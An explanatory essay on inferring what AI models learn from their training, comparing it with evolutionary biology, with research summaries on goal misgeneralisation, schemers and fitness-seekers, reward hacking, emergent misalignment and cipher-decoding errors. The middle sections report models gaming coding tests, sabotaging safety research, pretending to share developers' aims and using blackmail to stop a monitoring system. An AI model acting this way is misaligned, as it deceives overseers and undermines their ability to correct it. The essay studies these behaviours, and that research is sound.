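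It doesn't follow that the learner acquired a habit defined by that property. Frogs catch flies, but they also snap at other small dark things that pass in front of them. According to the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, selection for catching flies also produced a tendency to snap at anything that looks enough like a fly. Flies fed the frogs' ancestors, but no further detail about that would show that a frog can tell a fly from a pellet.

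### Equal in training, different afterwards

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed the same gap in a trained network. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. This failure, in which a system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

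In Sober's terms, training selected for reaching the coin, since the game rewarded nothing else, but it produced a policy of running to the right. Going to the coin and running right have the same expected return on the training levels, so the slope p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B) is zero for every p, and reward does not favour either policy. If the coin were elsewhere in 2% of levels, and running right always failed in those levels, the difference in return would be 0.02 and the slope would be a fiftieth of its value if running right failed everywhere.

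When returns are equal, something other than reward must determine which policy develops. A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose it estimates the value of moving right as

value = w_c × c + w_e × e

where c is the strength of the signal from the coin and e the strength of the signal from the wall at the end of the level. In every training example c is 1, e is 3 because the wall is more conspicuous, and the correct value is 1. Any weights for which w_c + 3w_e = 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero changes w_e three times as fast as w_c, because its signal is three times as strong, and stops at w_c = 0.1 and w_e = 0.3. The wall then contributes 0.9 of the value and the coin 0.1, much as the tail outweighed temper in the rats. But if w_c starts at 0.8, perhaps because of earlier training on coins, the same procedure ends with the coin contributing 0.82 and the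 wall 0.18.

Both runs used the same examples and the same measure of error. The outcome depended on the initial weights and on the *inductive bias*, a learning system's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Here the bias favours the stronger signal. The bias is harder to calculate in a large network.

### Motives that would earn the same reward

Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, from December 2025, extends this reasoning to the motives of AI systems. It concerns *cognitive patterns*, a broad term for whatever inside a system drives its actions, such as a goal or a habit. The model is a graph of causes and effects in which a pattern produces an action, the action has consequences such as passing a test, and these lead to reward. Reward strengthens the pattern, which may then influence what the system does once people are using it. A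 pattern is fit if its actions during training cause it to have this later influence.

As with the rats, the successful pattern could be aimed at any of several links in the chain. *Fitness-seekers* pursue the later influence for its own sake, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* pursue reward as a means to something the influence would make possible, such as long-term power. *Kludges* combine narrower drives that together score well, such as drives to write the expected test results into the code and to flatter the user.

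The best-adapted patterns of all three kinds would behave in nearly the same way in training, gaming the specification whenever that increased their reward. Which of them develops therefore depends on what Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls "implicit priors", meaning properties other than fitness that make a pattern more or less likely to arise. One such property is generality. A desire for reward can be strengthened by every task, whereas a habit of hard-coding test results is strengthened only by coding tasks. Another is how little reasoning the pattern needs. A schemer has to keep reasoning that reward serves its distant goal, and if training never requires that step, it may disappear and leave a system that just wants reward. These arguments are plausible but are not measurements, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

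Differences that don't show up in training could matter a great deal later. Suppose one system wants reward for the whole episode, and another cares only about the return that follows its current action. If training gives a single reward at the end of each episode, the two behave identically. Redwood Research nevertheless thinks the second might be less dangerous, because no system could seize much power with one action, and a system that chose each action only for the return that followed it might not coordinate its actions.

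Redwood Research also proposes an "honest test", which would distinguish some of these motives much as moving the coin distinguished two policies. Developers would truthfully offer a system control of its own weights and training in an isolated container, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A system that wanted only immediate reward would accept, while one that wanted to remain in use would refuse, since accepting might lead the developers to withdraw it. The test depends on the system believing the offer, which it may have little reason to do.

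According to a 2026 follow-up to the original essay, the model's largest omission is reflection. A system may revise its motives by thinking about them, and the follow-up allows that this could be the main source of AI motives. The model also simplifies or leaves out many of the specific ways a motive can develop. Finally, it omits culture, which shapes people's motives alongside selection among their ancestors. The follow-up predicts that culture will shape AI motives too, once AI systems have better memories and communicate more with each other. Reflection and culture could keep changing a system's motives long after a training run ends, so even a perfect specification of the run might not reveal what the system would eventually want.

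### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner had already challenged the inference from "trained on reward" to "wants reward" in a 2022 essay. He calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such systems, because reward strengthens the computations in the network that led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations that preceded the reward were probably about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those.

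Turner replied to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it didn't produce animals that care only about that. The argument is close to Fodor's problem of traits that always occur together, but Turner concluded only that one can't infer from selection alone that a system will want reward.

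The argument doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner added in 2025 that when he wrote the essay, he had not understood that learning from text would let a language model think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning. Training could then strengthen those thoughts along with the others. Turner's account concerns which computations are present to be strengthened, while Redwood Research's behavioural selection model concerns which would do best if they arose. In both accounts, what training selects for depends in large part on the model that training starts from.

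Turner's account has a testable consequence. If training strengthens whatever led to a good answer, it might also strengthen bad reasoning that led to one.

### Good answers with the wrong reasons

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) looked for this effect. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the faulty one as a special case, which counted as gaming. The researchers first collected answers using a prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and the model gamed the tests in 28% of them.

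They then removed every gamed answer. They sampled ten answers to each problem to find honest ones, filtered the answers with another language model, and checked many by hand, which caught two or three gamed answers that the filter had missed. Only 146 examples remained. "Perfect" meant only that none of these treated a test as a special case. The programs could still be wrong, and one published sample counts swaps in the wrong direction.

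The researchers trained one copy of the model on these answers with the original prompt still attached. As expected, it gamed less than before. They trained another copy on the same answers but removed the sentence that encouraged gaming from the prompt. This copy gamed significantly more than the untrained model on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The reasoning that came with the answers probably explains this. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Suppose that, without the special prompt, the model would state that intention in only 5% of its answers. Training without the prompt then raises that figure towards 32%. With the prompt, the model already reasons like this fairly often, so it learns little from the examples except to finish with an honest answer.

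Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. This is thought to work best when both models share the same origin, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o gamed more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed a great deal to begin with, gamed less. But in every case, training without the prompt led to more gaming than training with it, so a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole cause.

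The same training data reduced gaming in one starting model and increased it in another. A model that rarely considered special cases mainly learned from the examples to consider them, while one that already used them often may mainly have learned to stop.

Turner, who suggested the experiment, regards it as a success for his view. A commenter replied that it supports a narrower claim, that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more likely, but perhaps through different internal computations from the ones that first produced it. This seems right, since the researchers could examine only what the model wrote. They also agreed that training on the answers alone would be a valuable further test. The experiment used one type of coding task and ordinary training on filtered examples, not reinforcement learning. The researchers do not think this mechanism explains why today's leading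 models game their rewards.

### Gaming without wider misconduct

Changing the training prompt can also have the opposite effect, so that a model behaves badly in training but generalises better. Anthropic reported this in November 2025, in a study summarised in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding environments with exploitable flaws. The models learned to game the tests, and then, in quite different settings, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

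Anthropic then told the models in the training prompt that gaming the tests was acceptable in these tasks. The models still gamed them, but the misconduct no longer spread. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, was the most reliable remedy Anthropic tried.

Jose and Stastny reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected results into the code, and the prompt contained hints about these methods. Training used the same kind of group comparison as DeepSeek's and lasted 24 steps. In one condition, the prompt also included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They ran each condition five times.

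The measure of misconduct was an average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another AI system tried to draw out deception, cooperation with harmful requests and similar conduct. The other two came from a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system, and one in which it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that its own trading programme would expand. Models that learned to game under the ordinary prompt became clearly worse on this average. Those that learned it under the permissive prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to game.

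The models in both conditions earned reward by gaming, so the fact that training rewarded gaming can't explain why only one group became worse in other ways. The usual explanation is that models learn from human-written text to associate cheating with bad character. A model that cheats against its instructions moves towards that kind of character, but this need not happen if the model has permission. On this account, the effect of the reward depends on what the model already associates with the rewarded act.

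The model may instead learn to misbehave only when the permissive sentence is present. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found something like this with two Qwen models. With an extra sentence in the training prompt, the models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time, but they almost never did when the researchers removed the sentence for testing. The researchers concluded that the habit was tied to the prompt and not deeply learned. If wider misconduct were tied to a prompt in the same way, tests without that prompt would miss it.

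The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) attempted an open reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that their models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, gamed consistently but did not consistently show wider misconduct. A prompt that asked the model to game produced the highest average rate of misconduct, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. However, Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that little follows from the comparison, because the rates were mostly so low and the uncertainty so large. There may have been too little misconduct for any prompt to prevent.

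### What has to be added to reward and data

Jose and Stastny mainly sought to change the initial weights instead of the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the Llama model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model seemed to accept this view. It described gaming more favourably, kept to that view in debate, and approved more of its own gamed answers.

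They then ran the same reinforcement learning with the ordinary prompt. If the documents had worked like the permissive sentence, the misconduct should not have spread, but it was worse. The four runs that started from this model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, while the five that started from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, this one gives the largest difference in that direction. The documents had raised the score on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

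A second set of documents had the intended effect. These 19,000 texts described reward-gaming systems as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. A model that both read them and learned to game its rewards gave consequentialist answers to moral questions considerably more often. Neither step alone made much difference. The reward program only ran tests on code, so no answer earned more reward for being consequentialist, and training did not select for consequentialism in Sober's sense. The trait came with gaming because the documents the model had read earlier linked the two.

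Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one environment, and 200 million tokens of documents is little compared with a model's pretraining text. A larger or better-designed set might have broken the old link.

Explaining what a model learned therefore requires at least three things besides the reward and the data: the initial weights, with the associations they carry from earlier training; the prompts, including any difference between the prompt that produced an answer and the prompt attached to it in training; and the inductive bias of the network and its update rule. All three belong to the training specification, and none requires a description of the resulting behaviour. If every random choice is also fixed, as in Gensyn's repeatable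 run, the specification determines the final weights exactly.

Initial weights and prompts are files that someone can copy, but an inductive bias results from how the network and the algorithm work together, and researchers can have the complete code for both without being able to work out the bias. They also have trouble predicting what a given prompt or set of weights will do. Jose and Stastny's first set of documents had the opposite of its intended effect, although the model had passed every check of whether it believed them. Anthropic reports that prompts which strongly bring out a behaviour tend to inoculate against it better, but that the relationship is too noisy to make choosing a prompt in advance easy, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection. For now, researchers usually find out what a specification will teach a particular model by training the model and testing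 it in situations that the training did not include.

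## Explaining behaviour by training pressures without arguing in a circle

People who study a company's model from outside usually have to infer its training from its behaviour, because they cannot see the data or rewards behind it. This is evidential dependence, and it is legitimate in itself, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. But if the fever is the only evidence of an infection, nobody can check the explanation against anything else. Evolutionary psychologists have this problem with the human mind, since nobody observed the conditions in which it evolved.

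### The environment of evolutionary adaptedness

Evolutionary psychologists think that natural selection shaped the mind to solve problems that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced. They call the conditions that produced a particular adaptation its environment of evolutionary adaptedness, or EEA. In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Primer*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) define the EEA as the "statistical composite of selection pressures" that led to an adaptation's design, rather than as a place or period. Each adaptation can therefore have a different EEA. Daylight, which stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years, is part of the EEA of the vertebrate eye. The EEA of whatever leads human fathers to provide for their children seems to go back only about two million years.

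This definition identifies the pressures by what they caused, so "its EEA produced this trait" is true of every adaptation and explains none of them. To explain a trait, the pressures have to be described without reference to it. That is easy for eyes, because a physicist can describe daylight without mentioning them, but much harder for fathers' care of their children. It would be circular to infer from men providing for their children that ancestral children must have needed their fathers' help, and then to use that need to explain why men provide. The explanation may be true, but it needs separate evidence about how well children survived with and without fathers.

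Explaining a chatbot's flattery by saying that the people who judged its answers preferred flattery is circular in the same way if the chatbot's flattery is the only evidence of that preference.

### One problem or many

Even someone who knew every detail of ancestral life would have to decide how to divide it into problems. Cosmides and Tooby treat finding a mate as one adaptive problem. They argue that it requires its own mental circuits, because a woman who judged mates by the standards she used for food might choose a huge chocolate bar.

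In *Sex and Death* (1999), the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths asked whether choosing a mate is one problem or several, such as whom to court, when to leave a partner and what to do about infidelity. This is the *grain problem*. If psychologists count these as one problem because a single mechanism deals with them, they can't then use the problem to explain the mechanism.

A list of problems also wouldn't show how many mechanisms had evolved, as the philosopher David Buller argues in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*. A girl could learn to choose peaches by imitating her parents, and later learn to choose a partner by imitating other women. She would use the same ability both times but learn different criteria for each choice.

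A text corpus has no natural division into tasks either. For example, shift ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and there are 25 possible shifts. If decoding them is a single task, practice with any shift should help with all of them, but if it is 25 tasks, a model should do best on the shifts that appear most often in its training data. A researcher can choose either division in advance and test what follows from it, but choosing one afterwards to fit the model's scores would be circular.

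### Evidence from design

Cosmides and Tooby respond to doubts about adaptations by arguing that people can recognise one the way they recognise a machine. A television has many parts that work together to turn a signal into a picture, and almost none that would be useful for cooking. They set three conditions for calling a trait an adaptation: it has many features specialised for solving a particular problem, those features are unlikely to have come together by chance, and the trait is not better explained as a by-product.

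Inferring a mechanism's function from its structure can avoid circularity, because one part may suggest the function and the other parts may then fail to fit it. Someone who guesses from the lens that an eye forms images can check whether there is a light-sensitive surface at the right distance behind the lens. Cosmides and Tooby also start from problems and look for mechanisms that nobody has noticed.

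The reply is weaker when a researcher chooses the problem after seeing the trait. If 20 candidate problems each have an independent 5% chance of seeming to fit a trait by luck, the chance that at least one seems to fit is 64%. By-products are also hard to rule out without knowing the past. CoinRun rewarded its agent for reaching the coin. An engineer who studied only the trained agent would see it avoid obstacles and reach the end of the level efficiently, and would probably conclude that the game rewarded reaching the end.

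Cosmides argued that once people exchange favours, cheats can profit, so selection should have produced a special ability to detect them. She tested this prediction using evidence from puzzles in which people check a rule by choosing which cards to turn over. When the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 19, 73% chose the right cards, compared with an average of 4% when the rule was about letters and numbers.

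Buller replies that the two rules differ in logic as well as in subject, because one says what people must do and the other says what is true. He also cites studies in which people did equally well with factual rules about realistic situations. People with a general ability to reason could therefore have produced the same results. Cosmides's prediction could have failed, but its success doesn't show whether selection for detecting cheats was responsible.

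### Guppies and their predators

Biologists can get better evidence by changing the selection pressure themselves. David Reznick, John Endler and others did this with guppies in Trinidad. As Buller describes the work, they moved some of each population from waters with many predators to places with few, and left the rest where they were. After 18 generations, the descendants of the transplanted fish matured later and at a larger size than those of the fish left behind. They also had fewer litters, with fewer but larger young in each, and put less of their resources into reproduction early in life. Buller gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

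We can predict the direction of change without seeing the descendants. Suppose a guppy that waits to grow larger before breeding leaves 50% more young than one that breeds early, provided it survives the wait. If 60% survive, waiting yields on average 0.9 times as many young as breeding early. If 90% survive, it yields 1.35 times as many. Safer water should therefore favour later breeding. Theorists had already made this kind of argument, and the transplanted guppies could have contradicted it by maturing earlier or not changing.

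The researchers also found that the change had a genetic basis and traced it to differences in deaths from predators. The genetic evidence matters because different food or water in a new stream might make fish mature later without any evolution.

A biologist can count the predators in this experiment without mentioning the age at which guppies mature, which is what the predators are supposed to explain. This is true even though, as a follower of Lewontin could point out, a predator here means something that eats guppies.

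Buller argues that if guppies can change this much in 18 generations, human minds may have changed in the 400 or so generations since the last ice age. If so, the EEA of some present-day human traits may include the pressures of farming life as well as those of hunting and gathering.

### Predicting errors from next-word prediction

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict a language model's errors from its training, and compared their approach to research on birds. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored food. A biologist can find out how much a bird relies on stored seeds without testing its memory.

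McCoy and colleagues started from the fact that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They inferred that these models should do better on tasks that are common in such text. The models should also do better when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer.

The argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

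P(input | output) × P(output)

In decoding, P(output) is how likely a sentence is as ordinary text, and P(input | output) is how likely that sentence is to turn into the coded message. Each sentence's score is the product of the two. With a perfect model of the cipher, every wrong sentence would have a P(input | output) of zero, so P(output) would make no difference. Suppose instead that the model is slightly imperfect and gives the right sentence 0.9 and one wrong sentence 0.01. If P(output) is ten times as high for the wrong sentence, the right one still gets 90% of the total score. If it is a thousand times as high, the right one gets only 8%.

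The researchers tested this with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words to make less likely versions, then shuffled the words in those versions to make very unlikely ones. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

They also tested all 25 shifts on the original sentences, telling the model which shift to use and giving it an example. In C4, a public collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these and below 3% on every other shift. It got 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with 3, and 2% with 2. Difficulty can't explain that pattern, since moving a letter two places takes no more counting than moving it three. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we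 are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Alphabetical order appears in C4 95,942 times and reverse alphabetical order 629 times, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. The researchers also tested number sorting, where frequency should make little difference. Ascending order appears in C4 21,562 times and descending order 31,378 times, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. A large difference between these two scores would have counted against the explanation.

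Shift ciphers therefore seem to be several tasks for GPT-4. Someone who counted them all as one common task would have expected similar scores on every shift.

One result did not fit, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from C4, perhaps with fewer online forums and more articles explaining ciphers. This is plausible, but they infer the training data from the behaviour and then use the data to explain the same behaviour. Counting the shifts in the actual training text would settle whether they are right.

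It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from next-word prediction in particular. A person decoding a message would probably find an ordinary sentence easier than a shuffled one too, because they could guess the ends of words. The experiments show that the frequency of tasks and the likelihood of answers affected these models' performance. To show that the training objective was responsible, researchers would need to compare these models with models trained on a different objective.

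### What happened with reasoning models

The next year, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) made a partial comparison in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. They repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On the cipher task, it ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

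The difference in performance between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared in o1. On the rare task of forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, GPT-4 had scored 3% and o1 scored 99.9%. But the gap returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

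McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with their approach, because training for reasoning should improve performance and next-word prediction should still leave traces in the model's behaviour. But they had said beforehand that o1 might be free of the earlier limitations or might still show them, so almost any mixture of the two would have fitted their approach. To make a riskier prediction, they would have had to say how large each effect should be. Because OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training, they also had to assume that it included next-word prediction, which they call probable.

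A trial with DeepSeek-R1 hints at how the likelihood of an answer might affect a reasoning model. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that R1 decoded a message correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly flagged the answer as possibly wrong because the answer "does not make sense in English". When asked to encode a message with a shift of 3, R1 produced correct reasoning and then a wrong final answer. A model that treats odd-looking answers as suspect will sometimes reject correct ones, but one example can't show how often this happens.

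The effect of rare shifts can almost disappear. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) is about ways to write prompts, but it includes a test with 25 encoded words for each of the 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4% of the 625 words, compared with 44% for Llama 3.1 405B using the same simple prompt. Even if all ten of o3-mini's errors were on the 22 less common shifts, it still decoded 98% of the words with those shifts.

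Decoding shift ciphers therefore looks much more like one task for o3-mini than it did for GPT-4, so how finely to divide tasks depends on the learner as well as the text. The test used only likely words, so it doesn't show whether o3-mini had also overcome the effect of unlikely answers. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

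Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas inverse reward design starts from a reward that someone has written. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to study models trained on human feedback, because the reward functions that developers fit to such feedback are hard to interpret.

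The main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every outcome earns zero, all policies are equally good, so any behaviour fits a reward of zero. Doubling every reward, or adding one of the potential-based rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell described, leaves the best policies unchanged. If an agent always behaves optimally, no amount of watching it in one setting will reveal which of these rewards it learned from.

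Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover a language model's reward from its answers and those of the model it started from. They assume that training found the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model. If π₀ is the original policy and π_E the trained one, this implies

π_E(τ | x) = π₀(τ | x) × e^(R(x, τ)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, τ is an answer and R is the reward. The number β measures how strongly training discouraged drift, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

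R(x, τ) = β log(π_E(τ | x) ÷ π₀(τ | x)) + β log Z(x)

Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 1% to 4% and leaves another at 10%. The first answer's reward must be higher than the second's by β log 4, or about 1.39β. An outsider who doesn't know β can't tell how large that difference is. The term with Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so an outsider can't infer it from behaviour either. In Brandon's terms, this method can recover something about the selective environment but not the whole ecological environment.

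Nobody can list every possible answer, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group that also contains four answers from the original model. They use the network's scores as the recovered reward.

To test the method, they trained versions of Llama 2 with five existing reward models, so they knew the true reward in each case. The rank correlation between true and recovered rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 in the results table, although the paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for all five. The same answer scored higher under both rewards in 84% to 88% of pairs.

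The researchers then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on the true rewards 46% to 49% of the time. So two rewards that disagreed about roughly one pair in seven produced models whose answers GPT-4 preferred about equally often. Recovered rewards can therefore help reproduce a model's behaviour, but that behaviour may reveal little about the details of the reward.

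Another limitation is the assumption that training found the best balance. Suppose the true reward gives full marks to blank answers, but neither model ever submits one. The answers then contain no evidence of the loophole, so the recovered reward could give blank answers almost any score.

Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can produce the same policy and say they need only one that explains how training changed the model. But a reward fitted to that change summarizes it. Using this reward to explain the change would be circular, unless someone checks it against the reward used in training or uses it to predict the model's answers to new prompts.

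### What outsiders can check

The guppy and cipher examples suggest a rule for explaining behaviour by training. A researcher should describe the training pressure without using the behaviour to be explained, use that description to predict a test result before seeing it, and choose a test that the prediction could fail. The researcher can already know about the behaviour when making the prediction. OpenAI, for example, compared the reward scores only after people had noticed ChatGPT's goblins.

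Outsiders often can't follow this rule completely because they don't have the training records. McCoy and colleagues, for example, had to use public collections of text in place of GPT-4's training data. One way round the problem is to invent a task, as they did with Boar Etruscan, a variant of Pig Latin. In Pig Latin, the consonants at the start of a word move to the end and "-ay" is added. Boar Etruscan uses "-uv" instead. GPT-4 converted 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan. Even without seeing the training text, the researchers could be fairly confident that GPT-4 had not been trained on Boar Etruscan. But words ending in "-uv" are also unlikely as text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the rarity of the task and how much to the unlikeliness of the answers.

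Models with published training data allow a test more like the guppy experiment. Researchers could add a thousand examples of a shift of 2 to one copy of a corpus, add the same number of unrelated texts to another, and train a model on each from the same initial weights. Before training, they could predict that only the first model would improve at decoding that shift. If it also improved at a shift of 4, that would suggest it had learned the two as one task. If a model's training data are secret, only the company that trained it can run this experiment.
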